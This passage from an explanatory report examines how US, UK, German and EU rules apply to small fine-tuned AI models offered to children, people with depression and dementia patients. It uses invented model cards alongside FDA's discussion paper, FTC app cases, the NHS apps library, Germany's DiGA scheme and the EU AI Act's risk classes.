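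Card B's start-up makes a claim much like Limbic's but lacks Limbic's studies and clinicians. The pilot wouldn't cover it, because FDA's discretion applies only within the Medicare programme. A company that sells a depression treatment directly to the public still needs authorisation.

### Testing a chatbot as if it were a doctor

On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how it might regulate such devices. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy, and it leaves open whether FDA would need new legal powers.

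The paper ranks each function of a device on two scales. The first is how much the software does, from giving information, to directing the user to act, to acting entirely on its own. The second is how much harm a wrong output could cause. A chatbot that describes a breathing exercise would rank low on the first scale, and one that tells a user to stop taking a medicine would rank higher. Both could rank high on the second if the user is suicidal.

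FDA then proposes to assess a device's competency through a process loosely modelled on medical training. Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation expert at a law firm, describes its two stages in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). Benchmarking would test the device on fixed sets of questions covering clinical knowledge and safe behaviour, among other things. Clinical confirmation would then assess how it interacts with people, for example through conversations with actors playing patients, or by running it in a clinic without letting it affect care.

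More than 500 comments arrived, according to the professional society RAPS's *GenAI*. Supporters argue that the approach fits the technology because a generative model has too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all, so FDA needs to sample its abilities, as examiners do with doctors. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the paper's attention to monitoring products after they go on sale.

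The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that the word "competency" suggests a general, humanlike ability. It wants FDA to test specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and to count both missed emergencies and needless referrals. Lenz argues that the two stages are ordinary device testing under new names, and that FDA hasn't explained how a maker should set the pass mark. Other lawyers doubt that FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

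The Chamber's point about tasks is the most useful one for small models. A counselling chatbot could pass a psychiatry exam and still treat a question that hints at a suicide plan as trivia, which is how the larger models in the crisis study failed. But FDA could test both tasks and competency, and its second stage could include simulated patients who hide a crisis.

FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would work for Limbic, whose clinicians see every session, but it can't work for a model that people download and run offline, because the maker never sees the conversations.

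The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA paper doesn't explain when a generative AI function is a device, or how the two scales relate to Classes I to III. Someone writing a model card would still have to rely on the statute and the wellness guidance to decide whether the model is a device. If it is, the start-up would have to evaluate the finished product itself, even though another company trained the base model.

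### The UK looks at function too

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on digital mental health technology in February 2025. Under this guidance, whether a product counts as a medical device depends on whether it has a medical purpose and whether its software does enough. An electronic leaflet about depression would not do enough, but a chatbot that tailors its replies to the user probably would.

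The MHRA also doesn't accept a general "not a medical device" disclaimer if the manufacturer makes medical claims elsewhere, so a model card containing both would still describe a device. Authorisation is possible in the UK, where Limbic was the first company to get Class IIa certification for a mental health AI product, according to Fierce Healthcare.

### One word on each card

The table applies these tests to the three fictional cards, first as written and then with a small change. The answers are likely interpretations, because no regulator has ruled on cards like these.

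| Card | Wording | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, as written | "Safe for ages 6 and up" | Not a device | Not a device |
| A, changed | "Therapy for ages 6 and up" | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| B, as written | "Your CBT companion for anxiety and depression" | Device | Device, probably class IIa or higher |
| B, changed | "Your CBT companion for stress" | Probably a wellness product | Probably wellbeing software |
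| C, as written | "A patient companion for people with dementia" | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| C, changed | "A patient monitor for people with dementia" | Device | Device, probably class IIa or higher |

Card A's storyteller has no medical purpose, so device law doesn't cover the claim that it is safe for six-year-olds, even if it treats them badly. Replacing "Safe" with "Therapy" suggests treatment, but the student could reply that the card names no illness. A regulator would probably look at the stories, and if they were written for children with autism or anxiety, that would point to a medical purpose.

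Card B names two illnesses and a recognised treatment for them, and the line "Not a replacement for professional help" doesn't change this. According to the Chamber, which agrees with the point, FDA accepts in its discussion paper that a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer doesn't make an output that directs action any less directive. Replacing the two illnesses with "stress" has far more effect, because FDA lists stress management as a wellness use. "CBT" is still a weak point, because FDA already regulates computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders as a Class II device and advises makers to consider whether it regulates similar products before they call theirs low risk.

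Card C is the hardest to classify. It mentions dementia without using FDA's approved phrases, so it falls outside the wellness guidance. But to be a device, the model would still have to diagnose, treat or otherwise address the disease, and this one chats and reads out times that the family typed in. FDA's older policy on phone apps also leaves many simple tools of this kind unregulated. If the card used the word "monitor" instead of "companion", it would describe the model as watching over a patient's condition, which EU law treats as a medical purpose.

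Even the model in the original Card C could become a device, with the same headline, if the hobbyist added that it can answer questions about doses. The family would then be using it for treatment decisions, and if a wrong answer could kill someone, Rule 11 points to class III.

### Does this reward vague wording?

One objection is that the start-up can avoid regulators, trials and fees by being less candid about what the model is for. It can delete two illnesses from the model card and sell the same model to the same people the next day. Users in distress will still find it, but they will know less about it. The Chamber similarly warns that makers may design around the category boundaries in FDA's two scales instead of the actual risk.

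Regulators can look beyond a product's headline claim. A US regulation lets FDA infer intended use from a product's design and from how its maker distributes it. FDA also expects the wellness claims in a product's instructions, advertising and interface to be consistent with one another. If the stress companion displays a depression score, or its maker advertises it in forums for people with depression, the card's wording won't keep it from counting as a medical device.

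This works less well for a chatbot, which often has no interface beyond a text box. A counselling model and a general assistant look alike, and both will discuss depression if a user brings it up. The training data could show what the start-up intended, since few people train a model on thousands of counselling sessions to help with stress at work. But a regulator would most likely learn about the training data from the model card, which gives the start-up a reason to leave it out.

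The FDA doesn't currently oversee general commercial chatbots, although many people use them for their mental health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a charity for young adults with chronic illness, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of companions and chatbots, however companies market them. That would keep companies from avoiding oversight by marketing a chatbot as a general product. It would also make it hard to say which chatbots are not medical devices, because almost any of them can talk about an illness.

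Relying on claims does have one practical advantage. People looking for help with depression are more likely to find and trust a product that promises it, so a company that drops the promise will reach fewer of the people its product could harm most.

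## How did regulators cope with thousands of medical apps?

Regulators faced a smaller version of this problem in the 2010s. Anyone with a developer account could sell a phone app that promised to clear acne, spot skin cancer or lift depression. No agency had the staff to test them all, and the market now has more than 350,000 health apps, according to *Testing and Iterative Improvement of the CEN ISO/TS 82304-2 Health App Quality Assessment* (2025). US regulators left most apps alone and pursued a few sellers over false claims. The UK's National Health Service (NHS) published a list of approved apps, and Germany began paying for apps whose makers could show a benefit.

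### FDA decides which apps to ignore

In September 2013 FDA announced that it would regulate a mobile app only if the app met the legal definition of a device and could endanger patients by failing, according to the law firm Goodwin's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Mobile Medical Applications* (2013). FDA would use enforcement discretion to leave alone apps that met the definition but posed little risk. Interventional News' *FDA issues final guidance on mobile medical apps* reports that this covered the majority of mobile apps. The guidance also excluded Apple's and Google's stores as long as they only distributed apps, according to the law firm Arent Fox's *FDA Releases Final Guidance for Mobile Medical Applications*.

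FDA's examples of apps it would leave alone include one similar to Card B. It helps people with diagnosed depression or anxiety keep up their coping skills, for instance by showing them a "Skill of the Day". FDA could reasonably call that low-risk, because the maker writes the text once and can check every word. A chatbot that coaches the same skills writes new text for each user, so its maker can't check it all in advance.

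The policy meant FDA did not have to review symptom diaries and pollen alerts, but riskier apps also stayed on sale. *The evolution of mobile apps for asthma* (2015) describes two apps that used the phone's microphone to analyse the sound of a user's breath. Physical tools for measuring breathing, such as peak flow meters, are Class II devices in the US. Neither app seemed to have regulatory approval, but people could download both in November 2014, more than a year after the guidance.

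Regulation was particularly weak for mental health apps. *Regulating digital health technologies with transparency* (2019) argues that the FDA's discretion left many or most of them without any evaluation, even when a reasonable customer would read their claims as medical.

In December 2016 Congress wrote part of this approach into law through the 21st Century Cures Act, which created the exclusions from the device definition, including the one for lifestyle software. FDA can withdraw its own enforcement discretion, but only Congress can undo an exclusion. The Act lets FDA regulate some excluded software as a device, such as certain tools that advise doctors, if it finds that the software is likely to cause serious harm. That power doesn't cover lifestyle software. To regulate wellness chatbots that turned out to be dangerous, FDA would have to argue that they had never met the terms of the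 exclusion.

### Judging the company instead of the app

FDA still had to review the software it regulated, and its procedures suited hardware better than programs that developers kept updating. In July 2017 it began testing an approach called pre-certification. FDA would assess how well a company built and maintained its software, and a company that did well would get a shorter review for each product. In return, the company would monitor how its products performed after they went on sale. The nine participants included Apple, Samsung, Roche and Pear Therapeutics, a start-up that made treatment apps, according to RAPS's *Companies Reflect on First Steps in Digital Health*.

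FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains why the pilot ended. FDA limited the pilot to nine companies because a federal paperwork law requires agencies to get special approval before asking ten or more companies the same questions. The pilot could use only the de novo route for novel devices, and few of the participants' products qualified. Any special conditions FDA set for a product that did qualify would also have applied to later devices of the same kind, including those from companies outside the pilot.

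FDA also couldn't require the companies to provide information that the law didn't already demand, and it struggled to compare what they volunteered. It identified about 250 possible measures of a company's performance, such as complaints, defects and withdrawn releases. But it hadn't set its criteria before the first assessments, so the results were too vague to support decisions.

FDA closed the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that it would need a new law to run such a scheme. It also found that assessing a company could not replace checking how well each product worked for patients, at least for some moderate-risk devices and especially for riskier or novel ones. The companies in the pilot had engineers, complaint records and release histories to show FDA. The student behind Card A has only an account and one model, so FDA would have nothing to pre-certify.

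### The 2020 relaxation for psychiatric apps

In April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, FDA relaxed its rules for software that treats psychiatric disorders such as depression, anxiety and insomnia. Makers could sell such products without notifying FDA first, as long as the products didn't create undue risk. The company Akili used the policy to release a video game for children with ADHD about two months before FDA authorised it.

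For people stuck at home without access to a therapist, an untested app may have been better than nothing. But FDA also waived the registration requirement, so there was no official list of the products that came to market this way, and it is hard to tell whether they helped. The policy ended in November 2023, six months after the public health emergency ended.

### What sellers claimed and what they could prove

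With so little review before sale, a customer's main source of information was the seller's description in the app store. For *Using science to sell apps* (2019), Larsen, Huckvale and colleagues searched Apple's and Google's stores for apps about depression, anxiety, schizophrenia, self-harm and substance use. They found 1,435 results, screened the 350 that ranked highest, and analysed the descriptions of 73 apps meant for the public.

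| What the description contained | Apps out of 73 |
|---|---|
| A claim that the app works, for example by improving symptoms | 47 |
| Scientific language | 32 |
| The name of a specific technique | 24 |
| Evidence from use of the app itself | 2 |
| A citation of published research | 1 |
| A medical disclaimer | 20 |

Only two apps offered any evidence, and it was weak. One described a pilot study, and the other reported that users often felt better after using it. The only citation supported a questionnaire in the app, not the app itself.

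Larsen and colleagues then searched the literature for evidence on the techniques that 24 of the apps named. Eight apps named at least one technique for which the team found no evidence, such as "binaural beats", in which each ear hears a slightly different tone. The most common technique was cognitive behavioural therapy, which has good evidence, but the team warns that an app can claim to offer this therapy and have little in common with it. Card B's headline has the same weakness, because research on human therapists doesn't show that a 4-billion-parameter model can do their job.

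The study covers only the text of highly ranked apps at one point in time, and the team did not test what the apps did. In the same two stores, Marshall, Dunstan and Bartik (2019), in *The Digital Psychiatrist*, looked at apps that claimed to treat depression or anxiety. Only 3.41% had research to justify their claims, and people involved in developing the apps had done most of it.

Customers couldn't make up for this by reading reviews. *Smartphones in mental health* (2020) describes a very popular blood pressure app that users rated highly although its readings were inaccurate. Users with no other measurement to compare have no way of noticing that a reading is wrong.

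### The FTC goes after false claims

The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, enforces US law against deceptive advertising. It can act against a seller that lacked adequate evidence for its advertised claims without deciding whether the app is a medical device. The table shows five products from the FTC's early cases. One company lost by default and the other sellers settled, but a settlement is not an admission of wrongdoing.

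| Product and year | Claim | Evidence the FTC found lacking | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcneApp, 2011 | Coloured light from a phone screen treats acne | Proof that the app works, which the journal study in its advertising did not provide | $14,294 |
| Acne Pwner, 2011 | The same | Any adequate support | $1,700 |
| MelApp, 2015 | A photo of a mole shows the risk of melanoma, a skin cancer, even at an early stage | Adequate evidence of accuracy | $17,963 |
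| Mole Detective, 2015 | The same | Adequate evidence of accuracy | $3,930 from the developer |
| Lumosity, 2016 | Brain games improve results at school and work, and protect against dementia | Adequate studies of these benefits | $2 million |

The AcneApp advertisement cited a study in the *British Journal of Dermatology* in which blue and red light reduced blemishes by 76%. The FTC objected that the study didn't show that light from a phone would do the same. In the melanoma settlements, the FTC required human clinical testing of the device itself to support any future claim that it could detect the disease. By that standard, the start-up behind Card B would need a trial of its chatbot.

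The FTC case against Lumos Labs, which makes Lumosity, concerned two of the groups in the invented cards. The company advertised better performance at school, and it bought hundreds of search keywords, including terms related to dementia and Alzheimer's disease. Subscriptions cost from $14.95 for a month to $299.95 for life. The order included a $50 million judgment, but the company had to pay only $2 million because of its finances. It also had to tell subscribers about the case and give them an easy way to cancel.

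The payments in the other cases were small. AcneApp had about 11,600 downloads at $1.99, which would be roughly $23,000 in sales if everyone paid full price, and its two marketers gave up about 60% of that. Avrom Lasarow, a later seller of Mole Detective, agreed to a judgment of $58,623, which the FTC suspended because he couldn't pay. The orders matter more for future conduct, since at the time each violation of a final FTC order could bring a penalty of up to $16,000.

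Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen voted against the melanoma cases. She saw "little reason to think" that customers expected the apps to be as accurate as a dermatologist, according to Happi's *FTC Cracks Down on Melanoma Detection Apps* (2015). If she was right, the sellers had promised less and needed less evidence. Card B's start-up could similarly argue that a "companion" promises less than a therapist, and point to its disclaimer. That argument is weaker for a reader during a depressive episode, who may badly want to believe the headline.

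These cases made clear what counts as evidence, but three years after the Lumosity settlement, Larsen and colleagues reported that most of the leading mental health apps they reviewed still claimed to work without offering direct evidence.

### The NHS approves apps, then closes its library

The NHS took the opposite approach and recommended apps. Its Health Apps Library opened in March 2013 and listed apps that had passed a review of clinical safety and compliance with data protection law. Patients could reasonably assume that a listed app would handle their information properly.

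Huckvale, Prieto and colleagues (2015), in *Unaddressed privacy risks in accredited health and wellness apps*, checked whether that was true. Over six months, they entered made-up personal details into 79 of the 88 apps that were in the library in July 2013 and intercepted everything the apps sent. None of the apps encrypted the personal information it stored on the phone. Of the 35 apps that sent identifying information over the internet, 23 did so without encryption, and four of these sent health information along with it.

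The reviewers had missed this because they relied largely on what developers told them. A developer had to declare any data the app transmitted and show that it had registered with the UK's data protection regulator. No app broke an explicit promise in its privacy policy, but many policies were too vague to contain one. Of the 49 apps that transmitted information and had a policy, 38 didn't say what personal information they sent.

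Huckvale and colleagues told the library about the vulnerabilities in November 2014. By the time the study appeared in September 2015, the library had removed the apps that leaked the most data, according to BBC News' *NHS-approved apps found 'leaking' ID data*. The whole library closed on 16 October, at the end of what its website called a "period of testing". Digital Health News' *NHS health apps library to close* (2015) had reported the planned closure a week before. NHS Choices, the website that hosted the library, asked developers to remove any logos or references mentioning it.

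The study tested the apps' privacy, not whether they helped anyone, but the weakness it found applies to any approval based on a form, because a developer can fill in the form honestly and still not know about a fault. The same is true of a model card and of a developer's declaration to Apple that an app isn't a medical device. Security problems also persisted outside the library. *On the privacy of mental health apps* (2022) examined 27 apps and rated 20 of them at critical security risk.

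The UK government is still pursuing the idea, and in *Digitising the NHS* it promises a "Health Store App Marketplace" of approved products by December 2028.

### Germany pays for apps that prove a benefit

Since 2020, German doctors have been able to prescribe certain apps, known as DiGA (digital health applications), and public health insurers pay for them. The federal medicines and devices agency, BfArM, has three months to assess each submitted app, including its data protection, usability and evidence of benefit. If a lower-risk app has no proof of benefit yet, BfArM can list it for a trial period of one year, or two at most. The maker must prove the benefit by the end of that period or lose the listing.

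The insurers' national association, GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), counted 74 apps admitted by the end of 2025. Only 14 had proof of benefit at the start. Of the 60 that entered on trial, 34 later won a permanent place, 10 were still on trial, and BfArM had removed 16 for failing to show a benefit, about a third of those whose trials had finished. About one in five of the 34 permanent apps kept its place only with restrictions on its original scope.

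The removals suggest that the deadline works, since so many developers who were confident enough to apply could not prove their case. The makers' association, Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung, reports in its *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026) that all permanently listed apps had evidence from randomised controlled trials, which randomly assign some people to use the app and compare them with people who were not assigned to it. The association has an interest in saying so, but that share is far above the 3.41% of apps in the study by Marshall and colleagues.

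The insurers object to the cost. Makers set their own prices for the first year, and the average has reached €544, while the prices that insurers later negotiate average €227. The insurers complain that they have been paying for products without proven benefits, and they want BfArM to stop admitting apps on trial. Some makers went bankrupt while they still owed the insurers refunds. The medical technology association BVMed calls the insurers' conclusions one-sided and blames requirements that it considers partly unclear or very demanding.

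The directory has stayed small, with 62 apps in October 2026, 30 of them for mental health, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026). An average of about 14 new apps a year is manageable for BfArM, but users add over 3,000 models a day to Hugging Face. Products in the highest risk class, III, can't enter the directory, so a strict reading of the EU's Rule 11 would shut out the start-up behind Card B even if its trial succeeded.

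The German scheme also works only because companies will pay for a trial if insurers then pay for the app. The hobbyist behind Card C gave the model away and has no reason to spend money proving that it helps.

### Careful companies that closed

Woebot was one of the most carefully built mental health chatbots. Alison Darcy, a psychologist, launched it in 2017 to teach skills from cognitive behavioural therapy. The company's staff wrote the replies in advance, so it couldn't invent advice as a language model can. In a small two-week trial with 70 students, depression symptoms fell more among those who used Woebot than among those given an e-book about depression.

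Woebot's maker shut the app down on 30 June 2025, after about 1.5 million people had used it. Darcy attributed the closure largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting FDA's requirements for authorisation. Newer chatbots built on language models had also made Woebot's scripted replies look dated. People who wanted to talk to a machine about their depression could still use a general chatbot, which nobody had authorised for that purpose, or download a model fine-tuned for counselling.

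Strict rules are not the only reason careful companies leave the market to careless ones. In 2017 Pear Therapeutics won the first FDA authorisation for a prescription treatment app, for substance use disorder, and it was among the nine companies in the pre-certification pilot. Authorisation was expensive, but Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023 because too few insurers would pay for its products.

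### What carries over to uploaded models

The methods used on apps relied on facts that often don't hold for a model on a hub.

| | Health app | Small model on a hub |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | A developer with a store account | An uploader who may give only a username |
| Version | The seller's current release | The original, plus compressed copies and further fine-tunes |
| Claim | In the store description, which the buyer can read | On the model card, which users of an app or toy may never see |
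| Money | Often a price or subscription | Usually none |
| Withdrawal | The store can stop sales, and the seller can switch off any server | The hub can stop new downloads, but existing copies keep working |

The FTC could follow Mole Detective from its American developer to a second seller in the UK because both sold it under their own names. It could also calculate a payment from sales, and Lumos Labs could contact its subscribers. Card C's model has no sales, and it has no list of users unless the uploader gated access to it. Without that list, the hobbyist who wanted to warn the 23 or so people who downloaded the model could only post a notice on its page.

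Testing is harder too. Huckvale and colleagues switched off updates for six months so that the apps would not change. A tester can also fix the version of a model on a hub, because the hub records changes to each repository and the tester can name the exact file. But the result applies only to that file, not to compressed copies or further fine-tunes.

The most important difference between apps and models is that a model's stated function is a poorer guide to its risk. FDA could put a mood diary in the low-risk group because it does one thing, but a storyteller built on a general-purpose model can still answer questions about medication or self-harm, whatever purpose is listed on its model card. Sorting models by stated function, as FDA sorted apps, will therefore put some in the wrong group.

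The FTC's standard of evidence and the method of checking claims by reading them both carry over to small open models. Larsen and colleagues read only the public text of 73 apps and found that sellers rarely backed up their claims. Someone could do the same with model cards that mention children, therapy or dementia.

FDA's exemption for app stores would be easy to extend to hubs that only host files, since they too distribute other people's products. A Space is harder to fit under the exemption because the hub also runs the model, and the 2013 guidance was written for stores that did not run the apps they distributed.

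## How does the EU AI Act treat a free model made for vulnerable users?

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, places a full set of safety duties on high-risk systems, and requires chatbots to tell people they are talking to a machine. Most other systems have almost no duties. A free chatbot for children, patients or old people usually has only the disclosure duty. It becomes high-risk mainly when medical device law requires an independent body to check it, when a manufacturer builds it into certain toys, or when it reads emotions from a face or voice.

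*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a mark-up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the combined text.

### Is the upload a model or a system?

The Act's bans, high-risk duties and disclosure duty apply to AI systems. Article 3(1) defines a system as machine-based, designed to work with some autonomy, and able to infer from its input how to produce outputs such as text or recommendations. According to recital 97 in the Act's preamble, a model is not a system until it has further components, such as a user interface.

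The student behind Card A therefore published both a model (the weights on the hub) and a system (the Space with its chat window). The start-up's phone app for Card B is also a system, but its free weights alone are not. Card C is a system when it runs in the hobbyist's kitchen, but people who download it get a model and have to connect it to a loudspeaker themselves.

The distinction between a model and a system matters because suitability claims usually appear on the model's page. A page offering "Your CBT companion for anxiety and depression" may describe a file that the high-risk rules don't yet cover. An authority could argue that a model is in practice a system if it has a stated use, instructions and a format that opens in an ordinary desktop program, and the Act's definition of an AI system doesn't settle the question.

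### Do the rules for general-purpose models reach a small fine-tune?

The Act has separate rules for models, but only for general-purpose ones. Article 3(63) defines these as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Base models such as Gemma and Qwen probably fit. A storytelling model made from one of them keeps much of that range, so by the definition alone it might fit too.

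Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If that figure is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations. Nearly all hobbyists fall below it.

The psychiatric fine-tunes by Bandara and colleagues took at most 35 minutes each on an A100 processor, which can perform about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at its peak. That is at most about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ operations each, or about 1/50,000 of the fallback threshold. The original developer keeps its duties for the base model, and the fine-tuner takes on none.

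Crossing the threshold for a general-purpose AI model would change little for users. For models under a free and open-source licence, Article 53 mainly requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, neither of which shows whether a model is suitable for a six-year-old.

### Does the open-source exemption hold?

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 (bans) or Article 50 (disclosure duties). Article 50 covers systems meant to interact directly with people, so every chatbot loses the exemption. This makes little difference to a hobbyist, because the exemption would have removed only minor duties, such as supporting AI literacy among staff, which hobbyists don't have.

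Some uploads would not qualify for the open-source exemption. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the similar exemption for general-purpose models exclude licences that restrict use above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licence does. Recital 103 also withholds the open-source exceptions from components that someone sells or otherwise makes money from, though uploading to an open repository doesn't count as making money. The start-up behind Card B sells an app, so it could at best claim the exemption for its free weights.

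### Who is the provider?

Most duties fall on the provider. Article 3(3) defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name, for payment or free of charge. Providers outside the EU are also covered if they place the system on the EU market.

The student and the hobbyist have a better defence in the definition of "placing on the market" than in the open-source exemption. Placing on the market requires a commercial activity, and they can argue that theirs is not commercial, as they can under device law. But the Act also covers "putting into service", which has no such condition. It includes supplying a system for first use directly to a deployer, meaning anyone who uses AI other than for personal, non-professional purposes.

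A care home that installs the kitchen companion is a deployer, but a family that installs it is not. The hobbyist could argue that a care home downloading the model from a hub is not direct supply. If that argument fails, the upload has a provider when a care home uses it but may have none when a family does.

Someone else can also become the provider. Article 25(1) gives three ways:

1. They put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
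2. They substantially modify a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk.
3. They change the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The third is the most likely with small models. Suppose a clinic takes Card A's storytelling Space and advertises it as a treatment for childhood anxiety. If that makes it a high-risk medical device, the clinic replaces the student as the provider of that version and takes on the provider's duties. The student must still cooperate with the clinic, unless the student had clearly specified that nobody should turn the storyteller into a high-risk system. Including that restriction on the card is therefore worthwhile.

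The hub is rarely the provider, because it doesn't offer other people's models under its own name. Article 2(5) does not change the hosting exemption.

### High-risk by way of product law

A system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment. Annex I includes the laws on medical devices and toys.

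For medical devices, the AI Act adds no risk test of its own. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the Act builds on the classes in the product law. Most class I software therefore stays outside Article 6(1), while software in class IIa or above, which needs a notified body's check, is also high-risk under the AI Act. Card B as written would probably be high-risk. If the start-up changed "anxiety and depression" to "stress", the model would probably fall outside both laws.

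Toys are harder to classify. The storyteller on a tablet is probably just software, but a manufacturer could put the same model in a talking bear. The bear is a toy, so the classification then depends partly on whether the chatbot inside it is a safety component. The amended Act excludes from that definition systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or user assistance, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

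The European Commission's draft gives an AI that recommends music in a connected toy as an example of a system that is not a safety component. A toy bear that answers whatever a child asks is different because, under the draft, a failure can consist of an incorrect output, and harm to health includes psychological trauma that significantly affects a person's ability to carry out ordinary tasks. Dangerous advice about taking tablets could be such a failure, and a cruel response to a child who reported abuse might cause such trauma. However, the danger must be more than a theoretical possibility, and a toy maker would argue that one bad answer in thousands does not meet that test.

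To be high-risk, the bear must also need a third-party assessment. Toy makers can sometimes avoid one by applying official standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. The Commission considers such a toy still high-risk, because the choice of procedure doesn't change its classification. The amended Act excludes products that need outside checks only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, so the bear's Wi-Fi chip alone would not make it high-risk. If the bear is high-risk, the legal duties fall on the toy maker that sells it under its own brand, not on the student who wrote the storyteller.

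### High-risk by way of Annex III

Article 6(2) makes a second group of systems high-risk because of their use. Annex III lists these uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list is exhaustive and does not include companionship, storytelling or emotional support.

The Act's high-risk list covers AI systems used in education only if they affect a student's path through school or training, for example by deciding admissions, grading work that counts towards a final mark, choosing a student's level or monitoring exams for cheating. It excludes tutoring systems that only give feedback and software that students use voluntarily without earning a recognised certificate.

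The European Commission lists learning companions for children with autism, dyslexia or ADHD among the systems excluded from the high-risk category. The companion in its example offers stress-reducing exercises to students with anxiety. A small model doing this would have no high-risk duties as long as nobody used its output for grades. If a teacher used a learning assistant's end-of-unit reports to help decide a mark, and the provider intended that use, the assistant would be high-risk.

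The Act classes emotion recognition under biometrics and defines it as inferring a person's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of typing. Typed words are not biometric data, so a model does emotion recognition in the legal sense if it infers sadness from a trembling voice, but not if it infers sadness from the sentence "I can't stop crying".

In the draft, the European Commission states that language-based AI social companions are not specifically classed as high-risk, but may be if their makers intend them to infer emotions from voice or video calls. It also treats a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood as high-risk, even if only the wearer sees the results. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so a kitchen companion that noticed a tired voice would not fall under this high-risk use, though one designed to notice a sad voice would.

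The rules are less clear for a device that turns speech into text and then judges mood from the text alone. The Commission's example is typed text used to judge an article's tone. By the same logic, a transcript should not count as biometric data either, but a maker couldn't rely on this with much confidence.

Article 5(1)(f) bans inferring emotions from biometric data in schools or workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. A storytelling toy bear that inferred children's emotions from their faces would be high-risk at home and probably illegal in a school.

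The third relevant area is essential services. A system that a local authority uses to decide which old people get scarce hours of home care is high-risk because it affects access to a service they depend on, but a chatbot that keeps them company all day is not. The same area includes emergency patient triage, so a small classifier like those in the previous tests could be high-risk if an emergency service used it to decide whom to help first.

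### The exception in Article 6(3)

A system with an Annex III use can still avoid the high-risk class if it doesn't materially influence decisions. The provider must show that it does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing a person's judgement.
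- It prepares for an assessment that someone else will make, for instance by indexing files.

According to the European Commission, a system that meets one of these conditions needs no separate assessment of how dangerous it is. The provider alone decides whether its system qualifies, records that decision before release and registers the system in a public EU database. If an authority finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules, it can impose a fine.

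This exception suits office software but is of little use to an AI companion. It doesn't apply to systems that are high-risk through product law, so the start-up behind Card B couldn't use it. It also never applies to systems that profile people, meaning systems that automatically process personal data to evaluate things like health or behaviour. A companion that tracks an old man's mood from his voice would almost certainly be profiling him.

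### When a disclaimer fails

Makers of small models often try to limit their responsibility with a sentence at the bottom of the model card. Under the general principles in the European Commission's draft, as in device law, everything the provider publishes counts as evidence of the intended purpose. A provider can't exclude high-risk uses just by saying so if the "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" promotes them. Limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the material.

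Card B fails this test because its disclaimer doesn't exclude any use. Replacing it with "Not for medical use" in the same small type wouldn't be enough. The start-up would also have to change the headline, the app's description and its advertisements.

The Commission applies a similar principle to products with no particular stated purpose. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit or exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. This is almost the reverse of device law, which a start-up can avoid by describing its product vaguely. A model advertised as "an assistant for everything your school needs" might be high-risk because those needs include grading.

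The principle probably can't turn a general chatbot into a medical device, though. The draft also states that Article 6(1) doesn't extend product laws to new products, so device law would still decide whether the chatbot is a device. The rule on broad claims would therefore matter most for Annex III uses, which few small models for vulnerable users have.

Vendors of large general assistants have good reason to object, since an omission in a product's terms of service could make it high-risk under the rule. The opposite rule would let any provider avoid the high-risk duties by describing a capable system in general terms. Under the Commission's test, a hobbyist at least benefits from writing down precisely what a model is for.

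Article 6(5) required the European Commission to publish these guidelines by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft, on 19 May. It took comments until 23 July, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but national authorities will still start from it.

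### What a high-risk provider must do

The table sets out the main duties and a judgement of whether one person with a laptop could carry them out.

| Duty | What it involves for a small counselling or companion model | Could a lone uploader do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management and testing (Article 9) | Identify foreseeable risks, including misuse, and test against thresholds set in advance, considering under-18s and other vulnerable groups | Partly |
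| Training data (Article 10) | Show that the data are relevant, represent the intended users well enough and have been examined for bias | Hardly |
| Documentation and instructions (Articles 11 and 13) | Describe the system, its limits and its proper use | Yes |
| Logs and human oversight (Articles 12 and 14) | Record events, and make it possible for a person to supervise and stop the system | Logs yes, oversight hardly |
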